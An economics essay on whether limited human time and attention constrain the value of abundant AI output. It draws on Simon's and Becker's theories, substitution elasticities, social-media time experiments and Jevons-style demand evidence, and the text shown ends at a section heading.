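# Human attention as the scarce input in an economy of abundant AI output

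## Human attention and the volume of AI output

AI systems write text, software and other media much faster than people can read them, and the number of these systems in use is growing quickly. People still have only 24 hours in a day, and while they read one document closely they can't read another. Scarce human attention could therefore limit how useful AI output is, because people may run out of time to consume it, check it, or direct the systems that produce it. We don't yet know how tight these limits are or how far AI systems can loosen them by doing some of this work themselves, and the answers differ by activity.

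### Simon's argument and the economics of attention

The reasoning goes back to a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints extracts. Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He illustrated this with a neighbour's pair of rabbits, which had multiplied. Whether there are too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce there is for them to eat, and lettuce becomes scarce as rabbits become abundant.

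Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018), reading notes on Simon's essay, credits Simon with turning the discussion from information overload, which is a matter of supply, to attention. This changes what counts as a remedy, because a manager who cannot get through the reports on the desk gains nothing from a machine that writes more of them. Simon's test was that a new computer or department leaves the rest of the organisation with less to attend to only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A chatbot passes this test when it condenses a long contract but fails when it turns a line of notes into a ten-page memo.

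In *The Economics of Attention*, a review that the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in its final form in September 2025, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) argue that attention is a basic productive resource, like land, labour and capital. It is scarce, meaning that people have more uses for it than they can serve, so attending to one thing means giving up the next best alternative. It is also rival, meaning that attention given to one task is not available for another. Text is not rival, since a million people can read the same article without using it up, but each of them has to spend their own time reading it.

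In a 1957 experiment that Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe, listeners could follow only one of two prose passages played at once, one in each ear, but had little trouble with a single passage at double speed. At least for hearing, then, the number of separate streams limits attention more than the total rate of information does. The same may be true of following several AI systems at once, though listening to prose through headphones is very different from watching several computer windows.

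Loewenstein and Wojtowicz argue that most of what competes for attention is lost. They therefore object to psychologists' older comparison of attention to a bottleneck, because everything in a bottle eventually gets out. They also warn that attention is several limits at different stages of mental processing, but they defend treating it as one resource where the simplification helps. Time is the simplest common measure. In that sense, attention is human time spent actively taking in, choosing, directing or checking something, and nobody can spend the same minute on two demanding things.

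### Consuming, checking and supervising

When someone reads an AI-written story or watches an AI-made video, the time it takes is part of what they wanted, so having a machine read or watch it for them would defeat the purpose.

A programmer who reads AI-written code before accepting it, or a doctor who checks a drafted letter, would usually be glad to have the time back. Review means that a person examines finished work before accepting it. Verification is the wider job of establishing that the work is correct and does what its user wanted, and a machine may do some or all of it.

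AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little human input along the way. Supervising them means directing, monitoring and correcting them while they work, as well as reviewing what they deliver. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which describes and tests a dashboard for programmers running several agents at once, divides the work into coordination and monitoring. Coordination means deciding what each agent should do, with what background information and in what order. Monitoring means noticing that an agent has finished, stalled or asked a question. Supervisors therefore spend their time in many short pieces, and the total depends on how often the agents need help.

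Economists know most about how people use attention as consumers. After reading the published version of Loewenstein and Wojtowicz's review, Conversable Economist remarked on how much of the existing research concerns consumers' attention. Evidence on attention in checking and supervising comes more often from computer scientists, and much of it is recent.

### How fast agents write and people read

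Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. In a 2019 analysis of reading-rate studies, Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Long and colleagues convert this to about 5.3 tokens a second and compare it with 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents. On these figures, an agent writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads.

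The agent speeds come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for their own daily work. The paper calculates the speed of each model call by dividing the number of tokens produced by the time between the last input and the last piece of output. The median speed was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex.

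Many of those tokens are not meant to be read. The counts include commands that agents send to other programs and the reasoning a model produces before it answers. Reasoning makes up about 41% of Codex's output, and the logs hold it only in encrypted form. Agents also spend more than half of their working time waiting for tools, such as software tests, to finish. Dividing the total output in the logs by the total time the agents took to answer requests gives about 19 tokens a second, roughly three and a half times reading speed.

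But 238 words a minute is also a generous estimate of human reading speed, because it applies to ordinary prose. Long and colleagues cite an estimate from the blogger Blake Crosley that focused people read 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, while agents write 140 to 200. Deciding whether the code is right takes longer than reading it.

Americans aged 15 and over read for personal interest for an average of 16 minutes a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026), which uses the American Time Use Survey. At 317 tokens a minute, that comes to about 5,000 tokens, which one agent writing 40 tokens a second produces in a little over two minutes. Someone reading 24 hours a day would get through about 457,000 tokens, just over three hours' output from the same agent.

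The 16 minutes exclude reading at work, where most checking happens. Long and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that a single user task leads Claude to take about 12 actions and write 3,200 words. At Brysbaert's average speed, those words take more than 13 minutes to read. By comparison, agents in Zhu and colleagues' logs took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a request.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how long the agents waited for people. The gaps before a person's next message made up 92% of all elapsed session time. Much of this came from sessions that people left open overnight or for days. When the researchers capped each gap at an hour, the share fell to 64%. The median session consisted of one request and had no gap. Overall, the agents spent more time idle than working, but the developers were not necessarily reading in the meantime, since some will have been at lunch or occupied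 with another agent.

### How much output there is

The capacity to run agents is growing much faster than the number of people who might attend to them. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the capacity for inference, or running trained models, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The two figures differ because they measure different things. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, and the world's stock of AI chips has improved faster by that measure.

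*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates how many working hours this capacity could supply. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many AI chips manufacturers could make, because this component limits chip production. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once. Agents using the most capable models, running day and night, would supply as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. These would match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers, since each agent would run 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40.

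The hardware could supply these hours, but nobody has yet asked for most of them. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will keep up or there will be a glut. Limited human attention is one reason there might be a glut. Suppose that every hundred hours of agent work took one hour of a person's time. The agents on the most capable models would then occupy between 1.4 million and 7 million people full time, which is manageable. The cheaper agents, which could do the work of 8 billion people, would occupy 80 million, or most of the American knowledge workforce. If the agents needed ten times as much help, the United States would not have enough knowledge workers to supervise even a seventh of the cheaper agents' hours. The ratio of human time to agent time therefore matters much more than the number of agents.

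*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported at the end of October that Google's API, through which customers' software calls its models, was already processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40% in three months. That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month through the API alone. A year earlier, Google's *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025* (2025) gave a monthly total of 1.3 quadrillion for all the company's services together.

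Keeping up with 32 billion tokens a minute would take about 100 million people reading without a break. Most tokens, though, were never meant for a human reader. Each time an agent takes a step, the model reprocesses the conversation and the files it has seen so far. The models in Zhu and colleagues' logs processed 54.9 billion tokens of input and wrote 187 million, a ratio of nearly 300 to one, and about 96% of the input had already been processed at an earlier step. If Google's count covers both input and output, in the same proportions, then only about 110 million of the 32 billion tokens a minute are new writing, and 340,000 people reading without a break could keep up. The true number is likely to be higher, because coding agents are probably an extreme case and an ordinary chat carries much less background for each answer. Headline token counts are still a poor guide to the burden on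 people, which depends on how much of the output leads to something a person has to read, approve or answer for.

### Three terms from economics

The scarcity of human attention might cap the use of AI, or it might only raise the price of attention. Economists have standard names for the quantities that determine which happens.

The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people want when the price changes by 1%. If the price of machine translation falls by 10% and customers order 5% more pages, the elasticity is about 0.5 and their total spending falls. If they order 20% more, the elasticity is about 2 and their spending rises.

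The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. A household short of time can buy a ready meal instead of cooking, but money saves almost no time in reading a novel, because an expensive copy takes as long to read as a cheap one. When the elasticity is close to zero, the scarcer input determines total output, and more of the other input adds almost nothing.

The shadow price of time is what one more hour would be worth to someone who cannot buy one. Suppose an editor has two free hours and three reports that each take an hour to check. Checking them is worth $300, $200 and $100. The editor checks the first two, so a third hour would be worth $100, the value of checking the remaining report. If an AI system then adds a fourth report that is worth $250 to check, the editor checks it instead of the $200 report. An extra hour would now be worth $200, twice as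 much as before, even though the new report may have cost almost nothing to write.

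## How time limits consumption

Unlike the editor with four reports to check, most workers can gain time, up to a point, by working less and earning less. Economists have used this trade-off since the 1960s to put a price on the time that consumption takes.

### Becker and the full price

An evening at the theatre takes hours that the playgoer could often have spent earning, but economists once treated the ticket price as its whole cost. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, included the time as well. He compared the household to a small factory that combines the goods it buys with its own time to make what it wants, such as a meal or a night's sleep.

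A household seems to face two limits, one on money and one on hours. Becker showed that they amount to a single limit as long as people can choose how much to work, because an hour taken from leisure turns into an hour's pay. With a constant wage, the combined limit is:

money spent on goods + (wage × hours spent consuming) = other income + (wage × all available hours)

The right-hand side is full income, the amount the household would have if it worked every hour. The left-hand side gives each activity a full price, the money price of the goods plus the value of the time needed to use them. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Time Based Competition Defines Digital Markets* gives the example of a $15 cinema ticket and a two-hour film. For someone who earns $20 an hour, the full price is $55.

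If the film became free, this person would still spend time worth $40, so the full price would fall by only 27%. For someone earning $100 an hour, it would fall from $215 to $200, or 7%. Becker warned that studies of demand go wrong when they look at money prices alone. If cinema visits rise by 1% for every 1% fall in the full price, they rise by only about 0.27% for every 1% fall in the ticket price, which makes filmgoers look almost indifferent to price. Internet use is a more extreme case, accounting for about 0.2% of American consumer spending in 2004 but around 10% of leisure time, according to Goolsbee and Klenow in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them*.

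The wage is only a rough guide to what an hour is worth. Becker estimated, using many assumptions, that commuters valued their time at about 40% of their hourly earnings. Atkinson and Stern (1979), in *A Note on the Allocation of Time*, suggest that dislike of work explains part of such gaps. People who dislike their jobs lose pay when they take an hour off, but they also avoid an hour of work, so they value the hour itself at less than the wage. At 40% of a $20 wage, the two hours at the cinema are worth $16, and a free ticket would nearly halve the full price.

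### Linder, Baumol and Steedman

If the cost of an activity includes the wages forgone while doing it, a pay rise makes every activity more expensive, but the percentage increase is larger for those that use few goods per hour. Suppose reading uses $1 of books an hour, a restaurant dinner uses $50 an hour, and a person's hourly wage rises from $20 to $40. The cost of an hour's reading rises 95%, from $21 to $41, while the cost of an hour's dinner rises 29%, from $70 to $90. Dinner has become cheaper relative to reading. Becker thought this explained why Americans seemed to waste goods but economize on time, and why they cooked steaks rather than stews.

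In "The Increasing Scarcity of Time," a chapter of *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), the Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued that people respond to economic growth by consuming more goods and spending less time with each. They hurry, buy more expensive versions, or do two things at once. A 2023 Marginal Revolution post, also titled *The Harried Leisure Class*, applies the idea to the United States, where income per head has doubled since the early 1980s and people have turned to fast food and television on demand. The blog ayjay quotes the economists Daniel Hamermesh and Jungmin Lee, who found in surveys from four countries that complaints about lack of time came disproportionately from families with higher full incomes. That fits Linder's account, although demanding jobs could produce the same complaints.

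*Income and Substitution Effects in the Linder Theorem* (Baumol, 1973) addressed a gap in the argument by separating two effects of a pay rise. The substitution effect comes from the change in relative prices, which pushes people away from slow activities, and Baumol restated Linder's claim as a claim about this effect alone. The income effect arises because a pay rise also makes people richer, and richer people may want more concerts and longer holidays even at a higher full price. Becker believed that time-heavy activities had mostly been luxuries in this sense, and that this was the main reason working hours had fallen over the long run. Whether people cut back on slow activities as they get richer depends on which effect is stronger.

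Atkinson and Stern showed that even Baumol's narrower claim holds only when people choose between two activities. With three, it can fail if a slow activity goes together with an expensive one. In their example, people take a long walk after a large, expensive meal, so a pay rise that encourages the meal also encourages the walk.

If cheap AI output lowers prices across the board, it resembles a pay rise, because an hour's wages buy more of everything, and Linder's effect should follow. But if AI mainly makes films, games and music cheaper, it lowers the full price of slow activities relative to fast ones, and people shift towards them. Becker cited evidence from John Owen that American working hours fell somewhat faster in the first thirty years of the twentieth century than in the next thirty because the prices of recreation goods fell faster in the earlier period.

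Becker's single limit depends on people being able to sell their hours. Someone with a private income and no job faces separate limits on money and time, and so would everyone if machines did all the paid work. Steedman (2001), in *Consumption takes time*, starts from the fact that every consumer has exactly 168 hours a week. Unlike money, those hours can't be saved, so people have to spend all of them on something. This complicates the usual economic assumption that consumers always prefer more.

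Suppose a novel takes ten hours, a film takes two, and someone with 40 free hours would most like to spend them reading two novels and watching ten films. Watching an eleventh film would leave too little time to read the last fifth of a novel. If this person can already afford the preferred mix, giving them more novels and films, or the money to buy them, won't change what they read or watch. They are satiated with both products but still short of time. In *Satiated Consumers*, Fellner and Seidl extend Steedman's approach by letting people choose the quality of products as well as the quantity. They argue that this kind of satiation explains why changes in prices or incomes often have limited effects on demand.

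### When goods can replace time

How much a flood of cheap goods is worth to someone with fixed hours depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. Economists often use a formula in which this elasticity, σ, stays constant, known as CES for short. With equal weights on goods (G) and time (T), the value of consumption is:

V = (½Gʳ + ½Tʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Goods and time both start at 1, so V also starts at 1. The table shows how V changes as goods multiply and time stays at 1.

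| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the goods | 100 times the goods | Unlimited goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between goods and time is 0.5, the first tenfold increase in goods captures most of the gain that more goods can ever provide. After that, 10% more goods would raise the value of consumption by less than 1%, while 10% more time would raise it by 9%. If the elasticity is 2, goods can keep replacing time indefinitely. People who disagree about whether time will limit the benefits of abundant AI output are therefore disagreeing about this elasticity.

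Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on consumption, but the ceiling may be too high to matter. At an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling is 16 times the starting value, and a hundredfold increase in goods raises consumption to only a third of that level.

The estimates vary with the activity. Nevo and Wong, in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Time and Market Goods*, studied how American households shopped during the Great Recession and found a high elasticity between spending and time spent on unpaid work at home. But *Saving by Shopping*, a 2026 conference paper, uses retailers' scanner data and puts the elasticity substantially below 1. For recreation, the only study Becker knew of, by Owen, pointed to an elasticity below 1. Fang, Hannusch and Silos (2021) found that goods could replace time in most activities but not in leisure luxuries, where people needed more of both together. They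 also found that households switch between activities more easily than they replace time with goods within one.

A low ceiling on value is therefore most plausible for the films, games and books that AI can supply in bulk. Chores seem different, partly because people don't mind spending less time on them. If machines did an hour of daily housework for someone with five hours of leisure a day, that person's leisure would rise by a fifth, and so would the ceiling on its value.

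### Spending more without more hours

Rich people already spend far more than poor people in the same 24 hours, so time cannot tightly limit total spending. Much of the difference goes toward higher quality. Becker noted that when families spend more on food, cars or children, quality accounts for most of the increase and quantity rises only modestly.

The CES formula treats two kinds of quality improvement differently. An AI tutor that teaches twice as much in an hour in effect doubles the pupil's time, which raises the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 from 2 to 4. Better illustrations in a textbook count as more goods and do not change the ceiling. Becker's example of saved time was shaving. Barbers still did much of the shaving in the 1920s, until safety and electric razors let men shave at home without the trip and the wait.

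Some goods, such as vaccines, airbags and well-insulated roofs, protect people while needing almost none of their attention. An AI system that helped find a drug for heart disease could be worth a great deal to patients who never read its output. Health and housing take a large part of household budgets, so this is a serious objection to any claim that the fixed number of hours in a day must stop consumption from growing.

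Spending can also go to status goods. Velikov's *What Will Be Scarce?*, a summary of an essay by the economist Alex Imas, argues that people value some things partly because others want them and can't have them. That desire never runs out, because it depends on comparison. Spending on status can therefore keep growing, but the gain to society is doubtful, since one person rises in rank only when someone else falls. In the original essay, *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to goods and services whose value depends on the person who provides them. These take the provider's time as well as the buyer's, and spending on them may grow mostly through higher prices.

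As Becker observed in his *Nobel Lecture*, progress has greatly lengthened life without changing the 24 hours in a day. Ten more years of life would give a person about 88,000 more hours, but wouldn't let them consume more in any given week.

### New products and satiation

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell makes the strongest case that new products keep growth worthwhile. In the paper's models, people can get only so much satisfaction from any one good, but total satisfaction can keep rising because new goods arrive. For example, anyone can already open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, and readers have moved their spending to new books, which are scarce while they are new.

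Trammell also argues that a new good can lower measured growth even though it makes people better off. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose supply grows 1% a year. People are better off because they have music as well as all the food they would have had. But as food becomes plentiful, an extra unit of it matters less, spending shifts to music, and measured growth falls towards 1%. A low growth rate after the spread of AI would therefore be poor evidence that people had run out of things to enjoy. In the abstract of an earlier paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell adds that growth models without new products usually understate the benefits of growth.

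These models have no limit on the consumer's time. The music lover in the example gives up nothing to attend the concert. When hours are fixed, a new entertainment is worth only how much better it is than what the person would otherwise have done. Suppose the enjoyment from an hour's entertainment is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and people always find the best option. The best of ten options averages 91 and the best of a hundred averages 99, so adding more can raise the average by less than one point. But if a few rare works are vastly better than the rest, the best available keeps improving as the number grows. Trammell's argument is most likely to hold for new products that save time or take none.

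Trammell also gives about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply will permanently hold back measured growth, even after machines can do everything. The candidates include natural beaches, historical artefacts and the human touch, but not the consumer's own hours.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers the possibility that people simply get enough. The paper starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners of capital live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, and total demand is 200 units on an island that could produce 10,000. Imas takes a real example of satiation from Luis Garicano. The price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not buy 40,000 times as much of it.

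In a numerical version of the model, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. AI cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Output falls by nearly half, mostly because income moves to owners, who spend less of it, and the model assumes that their savings never become investment. Lower prices don't make up the loss because people are close to satiation, so the part of their consumption that does not depend on income rises only from 38 to 40.

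Imas doubts that output would shrink. For that to happen, labour's share of income would have to collapse, and governments would probably respond. People have also long found new things to want, such as air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, and might later want AI companions and life extension. Travel, games and companions compete for the same hours, but air conditioning and longer life do not. Lighting also complicates the time argument, because a lamp needs no attention and people still reached a point where they had enough light. Goods that escape the time limit may therefore run into a different one.

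*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one automated good and one in fixed supply, such as land. If the automated good becomes ten times cheaper and people buy five times as much, they spend half as much on it and use the savings to bid up the price of land. If they buy twenty times as much, they spend twice as much on it, leaving less for land, which gets cheaper. The second case is a Jevons effect, in which more efficient use of a resource increases the total amount used.

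### Where displaced time goes

Two large experiments on Facebook and Instagram give the best recent evidence on how people shift their time between activities. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, apply Becker's theory to free apps. The full price of a minute on Facebook is then the value of the minute plus the annoyance of the advertisements. If Facebook becomes less attractive, its users have more spare time, so each spare minute is worth less to them. That makes other time-consuming activities more appealing, even ones that have little in common with Facebook. The researchers use the term "diversion ratio" for the share of the time Facebook loses that moves to a given activity.

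In June 2023, researchers ran two experiments, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, that offered randomly chosen American Android users $4 for each hour they cut their use of the app below a baseline. An app on each phone recorded what participants did instead. The Facebook experiment had 3,500 participants and the Instagram experiment 2,768, with half of each in a control group that had no incentive to cut down. Users offered the money reduced their Facebook use by 58%, from about 70 minutes a day to about 30, and their Instagram use by 60%, from 42 minutes to 17.

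| Where the lost time went | From Facebook | From Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Other social networks (Snapchat and Meta's other app) | 6% | 16% |
| All other phone apps | 55% | 55% |
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |

Among apps, games gained the most of the time lost by Facebook (14%), and YouTube gained the most of the time lost by Instagram (19%). The researchers calculated "offline" time as the part of the day not spent on the phone, so it includes using laptops and watching television as well as sleeping and eating. The estimate of how much Instagram time moved offline is also imprecise.

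People offered $4 an hour to stay off Facebook gave up more than half the time they spent on it, so they valued each of those hours at no more than $4 above the next best use of the time. The remaining hours were worth more to them. Goodman and colleagues estimate that Facebook's average benefit is $3.40 per user per day, after allowing for the nuisance of advertisements. If AI-made entertainment works the same way, a popular new service could take an hour a day from games, browsing and sleep while making its users only slightly better off for much of that hour.

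In the second experiment, which began in 2013 and is still running, Meta shows no advertisements to a random group of users. Compared with that group, people who see the normal number spend 2 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.6 minutes less on Instagram. Doubling the advertisements would cut use by an estimated 9% on Facebook and 4% on Instagram. Becker's theory predicts this when the user's time makes up most of the full price.

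Goodman and colleagues designed the first experiment for Meta, which was defending an antitrust case and had an interest in showing that it competes with almost everything. The judge called the evidence "compelling" and ruled for Meta in November 2025. In a much smaller experiment, the economist Guy Aridor blocked Instagram or YouTube on the phones of 366 students. These students also shifted time to other kinds of app and away from the phone altogether. He concluded that these apps compete more widely than regulators assume, but less widely than the technology companies say.

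## When cheaper AI output raises total demand

People who cut back on Facebook could only move their hours from one activity to another. Executives and investors in the AI industry nevertheless expect falling prices to bring enough new use to raise total demand. Since early 2025, they have often explained this with a Victorian argument about coal.

### Jevons's argument about coal

William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's total coal use. An engine that burns less coal makes power cheaper, and he expected demand for power to rise enough to outweigh the savings. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that efficiency would reduce coal use. John Maynard Keynes later called the argument "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

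Whether Jevons was right depends on the price elasticity of demand for the power that coal produces. Suppose engines become twice as efficient and coal is their only cost, so the price of power halves. Total coal use falls by a quarter if people then use 50% more power, but rises by half if they use three times as much. In general, a 1% gain in efficiency changes total use of the resource by about (ε − 1)%, where ε is the size of the elasticity, so total use rises only if ε is above 1.

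Demand must be more elastic for greater efficiency to increase the use of a resource that is only part of the cost. If coal makes up 40% of the cost of power, a 1% gain in efficiency lowers the price of power by 0.4%, so coal use rises only if the elasticity of demand for power is above 2.5.

### Computing, AI output and human labour

In January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading chatbot at a fraction of the usual cost. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that "Jevons paradox strikes again" and that AI use would "skyrocket" as AI became more efficient. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) took this as a message to investors not to worry.

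Nadella was talking about the use of AI, but investors in chips and data centres needed to know about demand for computing. The two can move in opposite directions, and demand for human labour can move differently from both.

The investor Tunguz (2026) describes the AI industry's pitch as a Jevons argument, in which falling prices lead to more consumption, and quotes Amazon's Andy Jassy calling the demand the company already has for 2028 "striking". Aaron Levie, who runs the business software company Box, predicts in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that most tokens will go towards work nobody does today, such as reviewing contracts that companies would otherwise have signed unread. Levie extends the argument to labour in O'Reilly's *The World Needs More Software Engineers*, where he argues that agents will make engineers two to ten times more productive, so companies throughout the economy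 will take on software projects they could never afford before. According to the same article, the net effect on software jobs is not yet clear.

AI output, computing use and the human time spent on that output can change in different directions. Suppose a company buys 1,000 market reports a month, and each needs ten units of computing and an hour of an analyst's time. A better model then needs only one unit per report, and the company raises its order to 5,000 a month. AI output has grown fivefold, but total computing use has halved. The analysts' total hours have grown fivefold if each report still takes an hour, but they have halved if the model has cut that hour to six minutes.

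### How buyers of tokens respond to price

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how business demand for tokens responds to price, mainly with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Several hosts often sell the same model there, and their prices vary from day to day. When a host cuts its price by 1%, its sales of that model rise by slightly more than 1%. Some of that increase comes from customers switching hosts, so the elasticity of total token demand is probably lower. Demirer and colleagues therefore see limited scope for a Jevons effect in the short run. But estimates based on daily price changes miss demand from products that firms take months to build, so the long-run elasticity could be higher.

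Demand responded more strongly to a sale in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two new models, Terra by 60% and Luna by 90% for most of the 19-day sale. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, a sister model that launched on the same day and stayed at full price. These figures imply elasticities of roughly 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

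About three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models, which suggests that many customers switched. It is hard to judge how much they switched, though, because use of the other companies' models also rose slightly during the sale. Those companies' customers may have carried on as before, or the companies may have grown less than they would have without the sale.

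Rapid growth in AI use is also weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox than it looks, because models have improved while prices have changed. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. The average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, though, apparently because they moved to better models. Prices have risen at the top of the market. Tunguz reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5. Customers who buy more tokens at the same or a higher price are responding to quality, and their price elasticity of demand could still be below 1.

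### Adding the time it takes to use the output

Software developers can buy tokens without reading them, but a film takes up the viewer's own time. If a good costs p in money and t hours, and each hour is worth w, its full price is p + wt, and:

elasticity with respect to the money price = full-price elasticity × p / (p + wt)

The fraction is the money price's share of the full price. As p falls towards zero, the fraction does too, so each further price cut has less effect. A cut in the price of coal is diluted in the same way when coal is only part of the cost of power.

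The table starts from a film that costs $10 and takes two hours, for a viewer whose time is worth $20 an hour. The full-price elasticity is 1.5 throughout.

| Film | Full price | Films watched (start = 1) | Hours spent (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, two hours | $50 | 1 | 1 |
| Free, two hours | $40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Free, one hour | $20 | 3.95 | 1.98 |
| Free, two hours, time worth $40 an hour | $80 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

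Making the film free raises viewing by at most 40%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because viewers would have to give up better and better uses of their time to fit in more films.

The formula also implies that a Jevons effect is hard to achieve in film-making. The elasticity with respect to the ticket price is only 0.3 at $10 and doesn't reach 1 until the ticket costs $80. Below $80, cheaper tickets raise viewing but lower total ticket spending, which leaves film-makers less to spend on computing or anything else.

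Shortening the film has a much larger effect than making it free. If AI could deliver the same enjoyment in one hour, viewing would rise almost fourfold and the hours spent on films would nearly double. That would be a Jevons effect on attention, since people would use their time more efficiently and end up spending more of it. Someone who watched two films a week would go from four hours to almost eight. Those extra hours would have to come from something else, so people can't increase the time they spend on all their activities at once.

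The last row shows how the claim about labour can weaken the claim about output. If AI makes people's work more valuable, they give up more by taking an hour of leisure. *Jevons Burnout*, a blog post about this possibility, describes a weekend spent coding with AI instead of playing video games, and a Super Bowl spent managing agents instead of watching the match. When the value of an hour doubles to $40, even a free film has a higher full price than the $10 film had before, and viewing halves. This calculation leaves out the income effect, which could push viewing back up.

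### Artificial light

Imas's example of satiation, artificial light, came from a remark by Luis Garicano, who estimated that the use of light had grown "maybe 100x" since 1800. New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025) reprints a column by the economist Arnold Kling that quotes the remark in full.

British records show much faster growth. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) used fuel prices, fuel consumption and lamp efficiency to estimate how much light people bought. They measured light in lumen-hours. An old-fashioned 60-watt bulb gives about a million lumen-hours in 1,400 hours of use. The last column shows spending, which is their price multiplied by their quantity. All prices are in pounds of the year 2000.

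| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 |

Over two centuries, the price fell about 3,000-fold and use per person rose more than 10,000-fold, over a hundred times the increase Garicano guessed. Incomes grew nearly tenfold over the same period, which explains part of the increase in use.

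Garicano was closer to the truth about the direction of change in the twentieth century. Fouquet and Pearson separated the effects of price and income and estimated a price elasticity of about 1.2 in the early nineteenth century, rising to 1.7 in the 1860s. It dropped below 1 around 1900 and then stayed mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. By these estimates, with incomes held constant, more efficient lamps increased the energy used for lighting in the nineteenth century and reduced it in the twentieth. Fouquet and Pearson warn that their methods may have shaped the estimates, but the spending figures are consistent with them. Spending per person on lighting rose sevenfold in the nineteenth century and halved in the twentieth, even though people had become five times richer.

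According to Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), Jeff Tsao and colleagues at Sandia, an American national laboratory, concluded that over the long run extra demand for light has nearly cancelled the energy savings from better lamps.

Fouquet and Pearson suggest that Victorian demand for light grew so fast because good light let people work, study and meet at night. Light gave people more usable time, which entertainment uses up, so light is a better guide to AI tools that save time than to AI entertainment. Kling objected to the example because light was never a general-purpose technology, though he agreed that productivity grows faster than demand in some industries.

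### Travel

Travel comes closer to testing the time limit, because travelers have to spend the hours themselves. The transport researchers Yacov Zahavi and Cesare Marchetti argued that people in very different societies travel for roughly an hour a day on average. If someone switches from walking at 5 km/h to driving at 50 km/h and still travels for an hour, the distance covered rises from 5 km to 50 km. Individuals vary widely around the average, so this is only a rough regularity.

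Fouquet and Pearson cite British passenger transport between the 1840s and the 1920s as a possible case in which greater efficiency increased total energy use. AI that let people get through ten times as much material in an hour could similarly raise demand for output tenfold without taking more of their time.

### Cloth, steel and cars

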